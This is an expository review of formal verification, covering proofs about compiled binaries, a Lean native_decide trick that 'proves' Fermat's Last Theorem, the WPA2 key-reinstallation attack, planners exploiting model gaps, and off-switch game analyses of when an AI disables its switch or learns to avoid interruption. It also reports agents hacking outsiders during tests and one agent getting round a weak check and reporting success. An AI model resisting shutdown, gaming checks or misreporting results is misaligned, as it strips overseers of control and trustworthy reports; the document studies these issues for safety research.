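The clean result for the verified code, even after 105 million executions, is weaker evidence for the theorems than it might seem. Lean manages memory automatically and checks array bounds, so a Lean program without any theorems would also avoid most memory errors. A fuzzer that looks for crashes is also unlikely to detect a decompressor that returns the wrong data without crashing.

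The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's compressor produced, not files from an attacker. It would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

*Keel* (2026) describes a fairer comparison. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, if the kernel can establish that they are safe. Under one proposal, each program would come with a certificate of its safety, which a checker in the kernel would confirm. The researchers fuzzed their verified checker, Keel, and an unverified one with about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The fuzzing found five of the bugs that the paper lists for the unverified checker, including two that no other method had found.

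Keel already had a proof that it never accepts an invalid certificate. The fuzzing tested the proof's assumptions, mainly the assumption that the C code behaves on a real machine as the proof's model of C predicts. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) reports a similar but smaller test. An AI agent took under 30 minutes to write and verify an interpreter for 47 RISC-V instructions in the proof assistant Rocq, and 12 hours of fuzzing produced no crashes. The agent's workflow automatically converted the verified core into C++, so the safety of the running program also depends on the correctness of this conversion and the C++ compiler.

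### Proving the compiled binary

An AI model can also translate an existing program into Lean and prove theorems about the translation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Claude did this for a software kit for building agents and produced 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. If nobody proves that the translation matches the program, the translation becomes part of the trusted base.

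The alternative is to prove theorems about the binary, the file of machine code that the processor executes. This changes what the proof has to assume:

| Layer | Proof about the source text | Proof about the binary |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | assumed | assumed |
| Proof checker | assumed | assumed |
| Model of the programming language | assumed | not needed |
| Compiler | assumed, unless verified | not needed |
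| Runtime and standard library | assumed, unless verified | covered, if they are in the binary |
| Model of the processor's instructions | not needed | assumed |
| Model of the operating system | assumed where the program uses it | assumed, usually in more detail |
| Physical machine | assumed | assumed |

A binary contains far more steps than its source code, so until recently such proofs took too much work for most software. AI has changed this, as several projects in the autumn of 2026 showed.

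#### 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented joint work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. The starting point was OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes such libraries. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to part of a library. Claude proved 239 of these programs correct in a limited sense, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

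- *Property.* The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
- *Inputs.* The theorem covers every input under 64 MB.
- *Machine.* The model is a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. The program is statically linked, which means that the binary contains all the library code it needs.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs under 64 MB, but the lean-zip audit tried about 2^27. The proofs therefore cover inputs that fuzzing could never reach, and the work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude patched some of these bugs, so anyone relying on a theorem has to check whether it applies to the original library or only to a patched version.

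The theorems do not cover multithreaded programs or other ways of calling the libraries. They also do not prove that the libraries' output is correct. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy the property, unless an assertion in the fuzz test ruled this out.

Most users also run a different binary from the verified one. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own remark that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual Linux C library. The proofs use RISC-V and musl, a simpler C library. If a program is safe on RISC-V because its source checks the length of an array, that check probably makes it safe on x86 too. But this inference requires trusting the x86 compiler and glibc, whereas the binary proof had removed the need to trust a compiler or C library.

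#### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of libsignal, the main implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Their properties go well beyond the absence of crashes:

- *Handshake secrecy:* an outsider cannot learn the key that two users agree on when they start a conversation.
- *Authentication:* users are really communicating with the people whose keys they hold.
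- *Forward secrecy:* a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security:* after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the users have exchanged fresh keys.

The machine in the proof is a formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set. The binary is a small test program built around unmodified libsignal code. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the program covers only the parts of libsignal that handle sessions and messages between two people. The proof therefore does not extend to group chats or the rest of the app, which might, for example, show a message on a locked screen.

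A human-guided AI agent wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put the figure at over three million. The difference matters little to a reviewer, because Lean checks the proofs. People have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines that contain the specifications and the processor model.

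#### A complete Linux process on x86

The proofs by Zellic and V12, two security companies, are at an earlier stage. Leip describes a model in Lean of single-threaded, statically linked programs on 64-bit x86 processors under Linux. The main theorem covers one small program from the moment Linux starts it, through glibc's start-up code, to its exit. It states that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way.

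The theorem also allows a run to crash during start-up, although it limits what the run can print before crashing. A program that always crashed during start-up could therefore satisfy the theorem, much as an idle robot satisfies every safety property. One successful test run rules this out.

The theorem assumes the exact processor of the developers' test machine, because glibc chooses different code for different processors. On that machine, glibc's string comparison function has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 and 4 for musl's on RISC-V. The theorem also assumes that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory and that nothing outside the process interferes with it.

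#### Below the operating system

All three projects use a processor model, and the proofs for Linux programs also need a model of how Linux behaves. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents removed the need for an operating-system model in one case by verifying the compiled bytes of xv6, a small teaching kernel. The agents proved that xv6 does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. They did not prove that every process keeps making progress (liveness) or that one process cannot read another's data (secrecy).

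Instead of an operating-system model, the proof needs a model of the whole machine, including shared memory and devices. The processor part comes from Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the official Sail model of RISC-V, and one in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. Official models are still preferable to models that researchers write by hand, because many people test and use them. Sammler, Hammond and colleagues note in *Islaris* that proofs about machine code usually rely on handwritten instruction models.

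Instruction models generally leave out caches and prediction, so proofs based on them do not exclude leaks through speculative execution.

### The assumptions of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal operating-system core that keeps programs apart. Its developers have worked for many years on reducing its trusted base. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, reports that they extended its proof from the C code to the executable for 64-bit RISC-V. Their tool compares the compiler's output with the C program, so the compiler no longer has to be correct. The tool uses automatic logic solvers, which means that the result now depends on the solvers' answers.

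The seL4 project publishes a list of what its proofs still assume. The main items are:

- The short sections that programmers wrote directly in assembly language are correct.
- The hardware works as its manual describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are switched off, restricted or trusted.
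- For secrecy, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The project acknowledges that the secrecy assumption is not fully true, because programs can still signal to each other through timing. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced in August 2026 that it had proved confidentiality for AArch64 under these assumptions.

The assumption about devices is especially relevant to AI systems because the graphics processors that run neural networks write directly to memory. If one of them can write to the kernel's memory, it can change the kernel even if the kernel executes every instruction correctly, and a proof about the kernel's instructions cannot rule this out. Many machines have an IOMMU, a component that limits the memory each device can reach. An engineer who relies on seL4 to isolate an AI system has to confirm that the IOMMU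 is on and configured correctly.

### When the proof checker accepts a false theorem

A fault in the proof checker can undermine any proof, even if the specification and models are good. Lean limits this risk by checking every proof with a small program called the kernel. Users can bypass part of this protection with a command called native_decide, which accepts a statement if a compiled program evaluates it as true. Using native_decide adds the Lean compiler and runtime to the trusted base.

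In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed what can go wrong. The security company had found a fault in a function that extracts part of a string. If the starting position is astronomically large, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The trick takes three steps:

1. Prove in the ordinary way that the extracted part is empty.
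2. Use native_decide to "prove" that the same part contains text.
3. Combine the two into a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The Lean developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

A reader can detect this trick by having Lean list the axioms a proof uses, because native_decide adds one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a genuine computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the statement Claude proved is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. This check matters because the kernel would also accept a valid proof of a subtly different statement.

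Avoiding native_decide does not guarantee that a verified Lean program will behave as proved, because the program normally runs as compiled code, while its theorems are about the logical definitions. Before the fix, a program that called the string function with a huge position could have behaved differently from what its valid proof implied.

### What people still have to review

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that definitions, models and provers need outside review, though proofs do not. Anyone can check a bug report by running the failing input, but a verification claim covers every possible input, so one mistake in a definition can make it worthless. Keles welcomes proofs about binaries but considers the remaining trusted base huge. He would like people to name the properties proved about a piece of software instead of calling it "formally verified".

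The audits mostly support this division. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, and testing with Csmith found none in the verified stages of CompCert, apart from those caused by the processor model. Both records are much better than those of comparable unverified software, so the proofs themselves worked well, even though Keles urges caution about the label.

Low bug counts are weaker evidence that a specification is right, because a crash test cannot reveal a wrong specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports such errors in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder was correct for only one of its parameter sets. A function that derives cryptographic keys mixed up their order and still passed every proof obligation. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Comparing a program's output with that of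 an independent implementation can catch errors like the mixed-up keys, just as Csmith's comparisons caught errors in compilers.

Experts built CompCert and seL4 over many years, and other researchers examined their specifications closely. AI agents can now produce verified software much faster than people can review its specifications that closely. The Ethereum Foundation describes gaps found only after SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM, was verified, in addition to the limitations already known.

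The trusted part of the Signal proof is small enough to review carefully. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read its 26,000 lines in about 130 hours, while the 6.5 million lines of proof would take 16 years of full-time work. Leip adds that the proof checker and the machine model need to be reviewed only once, because later proofs can reuse them. After that, only the statements about each new program need review. But with this reuse, a single error in the model of RISC-V or Linux could invalidate many of the 239 library theorems at once.

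## Testing the environment model against the world

An environment model is the part of a model that describes what the world outside the system can do. Engineers can prove that machine code refines a specification because both are formal objects, but they cannot prove that an environment model is right, because the things it describes, such as a road or a radio link, are not formal objects. They can only gather evidence for the model and look hard for evidence against it.

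### A Wi-Fi proof without key installation

In 2017, nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used the WPA2 protocol. Before a laptop sends data, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms that both know the network's password and gives them a fresh session key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that the session key stays secret and that neither side can be talking to an impostor.

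Vanhoef and Piessens broke the encryption in 2017 without refuting either result. Their attack has four steps:

1. The laptop receives the third message, replies with the fourth, and installs the session key. It then encrypts each packet with the key and a packet number that goes up by one each time.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
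3. The laptop installs the same key a second time, which resets the packet number.
4. The laptop encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used.

The key and the packet number determine a stream of bits s, which the laptop combines with the packet p to get the encrypted packet p ⊕ s. (The symbol ⊕ means that a bit of p flips wherever s has a 1.) Two packets with the same number have the same s, so combining their encrypted versions cancels it:

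(p₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ s) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who can guess one packet can therefore read the other. Phones running Android 6.0 were more vulnerable because the second installation gave them an all-zero key.

As Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out, the attacker never learns the session key, so the 2005 theorem is still true. Its model did not represent when or how often a device installs the key, so it could not describe a second installation.

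Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a much fuller analysis in 2020. Their model includes the handshakes, a sleep mode, data encryption and the interactions between them. It is detailed enough to reveal the 2017 attacks, and the researchers proved that the patched protocol resists those attacks. A year later, Vanhoef described attacks that exploit how Wi-Fi splits large packets and merges small ones, which the model did not cover. The Wi-Fi standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and any feature that a model leaves out may interact with the ones it includes.

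### A safe following distance

In 2017, the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for self-driving cars. One rule gives a minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that when the front car brakes, the rear car may go on accelerating at a rate a for a reaction time ρ. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w, the minimum distance is

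d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

The rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² before it starts braking and (v + aρ)²/(2b) while it brakes. The front car covers w²/(2B) before it stops.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 76.7 metres. At the original 56.5 metres, it will hit the stationary front car at 11 metres per second, or about 40 kilometres per hour. The theorem is still correct, but it does not apply to this car because the car cannot brake at the assumed 4 metres per second squared.

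In 2019, Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined the physics behind the rule and showed that how hard a car can brake depends on the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the weather. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 1 metre per second squared, which raises the distance to 73.1 metres. Conditions can also change during a stop, such as when the rear car slides onto ice.

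They also extended the formula, because it compares only the points where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has the better brakes, with b = 8 and B = 4, the formula gives 1.25 metres. But the rear car covers 21 metres in its reaction time while the front car covers 18, so they collide before either has stopped. The original rule avoids this case by assuming that the front car may brake at least as hard as the rear one.

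A car that planned for the worst case everywhere would be so cautious that few people would want to use it. Koopman and colleagues therefore proposed dividing driving conditions into many small domains, each with its own parameter values. The proof then holds within each domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified its domain correctly.

This was partly an internal correction, since Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye. Mobileye's original paper had already left the numbers to regulators and allowed them to vary with road conditions. Letting them vary addresses the complaint that no single set of numbers suits every road, but the car still has to detect a wet road before it needs the extra distance. In 2022, a working group that Weast chaired produced the standard IEEE 2846, which lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must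 consider. The standard does not set values for these assumptions, so each developer still has to justify its own.

### Why a capable optimiser finds the gaps

A planner searches a system's available actions for the one its model rates best. Suppose the mobile robot can choose among 1,000 routes. Its model rates all of them safe but is wrong about one, which crosses the ramp. A planner that picks routes at random takes the ramp once in 1,000 trips on average. If that route is also the shortest, a planner that minimizes distance takes it every time, even though the model is still right about 99.9% of the routes.

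The same thing happens, more mildly, even if the errors are random. Suppose n plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. If the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate exceeds the plan's true value by an average of 1.5 when n is 10, 2.5 when n is 100, and 4.9 when n is a million. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. A better planner searches more plans, so the model's estimate for the chosen plan is less trustworthy.

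A proof that covers every permitted action in an over-approximation does not have this problem, because such a model never classifies an unsafe action as safe. But if the model omits a real-world behaviour, the optimiser will tend to find the omission whenever exploiting it would raise its score.

Simulators provide many examples, and Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected some of them in 2018. In one, Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller for the system that slows aircraft as they land. Some of the evolved programs got a perfect score by braking with a force that no real aircraft would have survived. The number was too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded a force of zero.

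Learned models have the same weakness. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside this model. In early trials, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When the model's predictions contained little randomness, fireballs rarely appeared. An agent trained under these conditions survived an average of 2,086 of 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. Adding randomness made the model harder than the real game, and an agent trained in this version survived an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

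A learned model can mislead a planner even when its predictions are accurate. Suppose drivers slow down so much in fog that crashes are no more common than in clear weather. A model trained on their records correctly predicts few crashes in fog. If a planner relies on this prediction to drive through fog at full speed, the prediction may no longer hold, because it was true only when drivers slowed down. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Safety claims need the latter, but most learned world models come without a statement of the assumptions and operating limits that would support it.

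AI agents now act on real networks, where a wrong assumption can harm outsiders. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. Anyone who runs such a test assumes that the agent's actions cannot reach outsiders, and a proof about the agent's behaviour inside the test environment would rest on the same assumption. The incidents do not, however, show agents exploiting errors in a formal model.

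### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their approach has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects;
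- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on the world staying the same. A self-driving car's record of a million safe miles may become irrelevant if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume such changes will occur, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

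The same changes can make a world model wrong. Their definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects "if feasible". Much of the dispute is about how often over-approximation is feasible.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case for provable safety in *Provably safe systems*. Even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible, and a small, simple program can check a proof that an untrusted AI has found. They apply this idea to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and then release it from drones. They argue that provably safe infrastructure could block the attack at every stage. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof that its product is safe.

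In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replies that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about an AI system's behaviour in the physical world, and that any guarantees will at best concern rough approximations over short periods. Structural engineers use formal models of bridges to estimate tolerances, without claiming to prove that a bridge will never harm anyone. Dickson adds that biology and chemistry have nothing like the complete set of symbolic rules needed for such a proof.

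In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that splitting the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on listing the threats directly and asking why each would or would not be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on random inputs, and supports formal verification as one method among several, but estimates that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of our own genetic material does.

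Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. This objection does not affect proofs like Moon and Varshney's, which do not model the AI itself. In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a user can turn an AI tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot. A safety proof that assumed a person would read each answer then no longer applies.

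#### Narrower claims

Defenders of the approach answer that it doesn't depend on the broad claims critics attack. A reply to Dickson calls the DNA objection a straw man, because the proposals include checks much narrower than a proof of harmlessness. For example, a synthesis machine could provably refuse any order that closely matches a list of known dangerous sequences. Such a check is feasible today, but an order that passes it may still be dangerous. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI design tools to rewrite known toxins as proteins with different sequences, and some commercial screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

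Omohundro answers more broadly that engineers should design systems they can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. Physicists also have laws that match every experiment on everyday matter, and each engineering discipline has models with known limits. But in practice nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell or a city from those laws, so engineers use separate approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors. They find many of the limits of these approximations by experiment, and a proof based on an approximation is only as reliable as the experiments behind it.

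The defenders' case is strongest for digital infrastructure, where much of the environment is itself software. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by a hired team on test systems that included a crewed helicopter. Even in software, though, the difficulty depends on the claim. A proof can establish that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that none of the program's ordinary requests will trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database.

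AI can speed up the writing of models and specifications, but they may still be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning.

The critics are right about biology and about any claim that an AI system will never cause harm in the open world. But for a brake, a firewall or a message parser, an engineer can often write a conservative model and test its main assumptions. The narrower proposals remain viable despite the criticism, but most of the bioterrorism scenario requires other defences.

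### ARIA's change of plan

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would allow a powerful AI's actions only if it could verify their safety against a mathematical model. The programme was to demonstrate the gatekeeper on problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

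In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million on specialised machine learning for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says ARIA also changed direction because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely.

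The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA is still accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Each team must state its assumptions and the attackers it considers, and a separate team attacks every verified system. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the funded projects. Keystone aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, so that one customer's queries cannot leak to another on the same graphics processor.

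ARIA's new focus fits the defenders' argument for narrow domains, although it was not a response to the critics. It also leaves the harder claim untested for now, because verifying a firewall does not show that anyone can adequately model a hospital or a power market.

### Looking for false assumptions

An engineer who wants to rely on an environment model can start by listing what it assumes. The stated assumptions are easy to collect, but the dangerous ones are often those that the model has no way to express. Going through the model piece by piece helps to find them:

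- For each quantity the model holds constant, what could change it?
- For each step, what could interrupt it, delay it or make it happen twice?
- For each connection to the outside, who else can use it?

Asking what could make a step happen twice would have been enough to find the flaw in WPA2, because the standard tells the access point to resend the third message. The answers to such questions also change over time. Dalrymple points out that power grids and water systems once communicated over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. A model in which only the operator can send commands may have been accurate when an engineer wrote it but become false when the system moved to the internet.

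The list will be long, so the engineer should rank the assumptions by how much damage each would do if it were false. For the following distance, this is a calculation. The starting point is 56.5 metres, and each row changes one number:

| Assumption | Assumed | Pessimistic value | Distance needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car's braking | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 20.2 m |
| Reaction time | 1 s | 1.5 s | 73.4 m | 16.9 m |
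| Rear car's acceleration before braking | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 62.6 m | 6.1 m |
| Front car's braking | 8 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 59.3 m | 2.8 m |

Most of the testing should therefore go to the rear car's brakes and reaction time. If all four assumptions are wrong together, the car needs 111.2 metres, an increase of 54.7 metres. The four separate increases add up to only 46 metres. The combined increase is larger because a car that accelerates during a late reaction has more speed to lose with its weak brakes. Assumptions that can fail from the same cause should therefore count as one item in the ranking. No formula gives the increase for a missing behaviour, such as a second key installation, so the engineer has to add the behaviour to a copy of the model and see whether the proof still succeeds.

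The next step is to try to prove each important assumption false. A hundred stops on a dry test track are weak evidence that the car can always brake at 4 metres per second squared. A better test is to load the car fully, fit the most worn tyres the law allows and brake downhill in the rain, because a single stop below 4 refutes the assumption. The engineer can also use an optimiser to find the test conditions that bring the car closest to a violation. The search has to include real tests, since an optimiser confined to a simulator may find only the simulator's faults.

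It also helps to have people other than the model's builders attack it, as ARIA requires, because the builders tend to overlook what it leaves out. Passing such tests is encouraging but does not give a failure rate, because the stops that an engineer or an optimiser selects are not a random sample of real driving.

When a test refutes an assumption, the engineer has to widen the model and repeat the proof. The engineer can replace a single number with a range or add a behaviour, as Cremers and colleagues did with key installation. Either change can make the model too conservative to use. At 20 metres per second, 111.2 metres is a gap of 5.6 seconds, nearly three times the two seconds driving instructors often recommend, and other cars would keep moving into it.

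The alternative is to restrict where or how the system operates. With all four pessimistic values, a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at the same speed needs a gap of only 47.9 metres. A car that slows down in bad conditions can therefore keep its guarantee at a practical distance, provided it can detect those conditions.

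## Models of the agent and of the people who oversee it

Whether an operator can switch off an AI agent depends on what the agent can do, what it is trying to achieve, and how well the operator judges. Several theorems assume that the agent is an ideal decision-maker and the operator an ideal judge. Real agents and people do things these models exclude, so a more realistic model is usually not a refinement of the ideal one, and each added detail needs a new proof.

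### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can take an action that may help or harm a person. The robot has the same goals as the person but does not know whether the action is good. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

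Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, deferring yields +10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, an average of 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action it is considering could be either good or bad. The person blocks the action exactly when it is harmful, so deferring replaces every loss with 0 and keeps every gain.

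Now suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4, and the robot then does better by disabling its switch. The threshold equals the robot's own probability that the action is harmful, as it does for any robot that favours acting when the possible gain and loss are equal. A robot that becomes surer of what people want tolerates fewer mistakes from them, and one that is certain the action is good loses by deferring to anyone who might block it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

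Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extends the model to other kinds of human irrationality, notes that a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use.

In the original model, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the person's wishes. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time, so that deferring has an expected payoff of 4. If the robot could instead disable its switch and consult a survey of other users that is wrong only 5% of the time, its expected payoff would be 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give the robot an incentive to disable its switch.

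### A robot with wrong beliefs

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Suppose the person errs 5% of the time, and a programming error makes the robot 99% sure that the action is good when the true probability is still 0.6. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it disables the switch. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which the human's warning has no effect. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the AI calculate 2 + 52θ instead. This is at least 2 whatever θ is, so the faulty AI always takes the risky action, and it ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason.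 It loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No game can yield more than 2, so the human has no strategy with a positive expected result.

Carey then hard-codes the AI to obey shutdown instructions. The human can now recommend the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one. A working AI scores 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty AI can take a route on which the button does not work. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut down to get it. A reward exactly equal to what the AI would otherwise have received removes that problem, but the AI will then avoid the button if doing so brings even the slightest benefit.

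The off-switch theorem does not apply here because the AI's reward function is wrong. This limitation is serious because people need the switch most when something else in the system has failed. Carey prefers a guarantee that depends on one small verified module rather than on all of the AI's beliefs and values being right. In the terms of a software proof, such a guarantee has a smaller trusted computing base.

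### A person who knows less than the robot

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the rational person and the correct beliefs, but give the two players different information. In their example, an AI has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

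| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks first but cannot say which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so the person agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best joint plan, and under it the AI acts without asking a perfectly rational person half the time.

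If the AI can tell the person which code it has, the person approves only the matching combinations. The payoff rises to 2, and the AI can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best plans whenever the person knows everything the AI knows, or the AI can communicate all of it. Short of these conditions, giving the person more information, giving the AI less, or adding a limited channel between them can each make the AI defer less often. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a better dashboard will strengthen the AI's incentive to ask.

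Their model still assumes a single decision, shared goals and no penalty for asking questions. They note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original theorem needs that last assumption. In the ±10 example, asking even a perfect judge is not worthwhile if the question lowers the payoff by more than 4.

*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, gives four conditions under which an agent that learns human values shuts down whenever an attentive overseer would ask it to. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The file-deletion AI does not meet the second of these because it does not know the version number.

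### Agents that learn while people interrupt them

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about anyone's wishes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and someone shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average of 0.5 per trip, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside.

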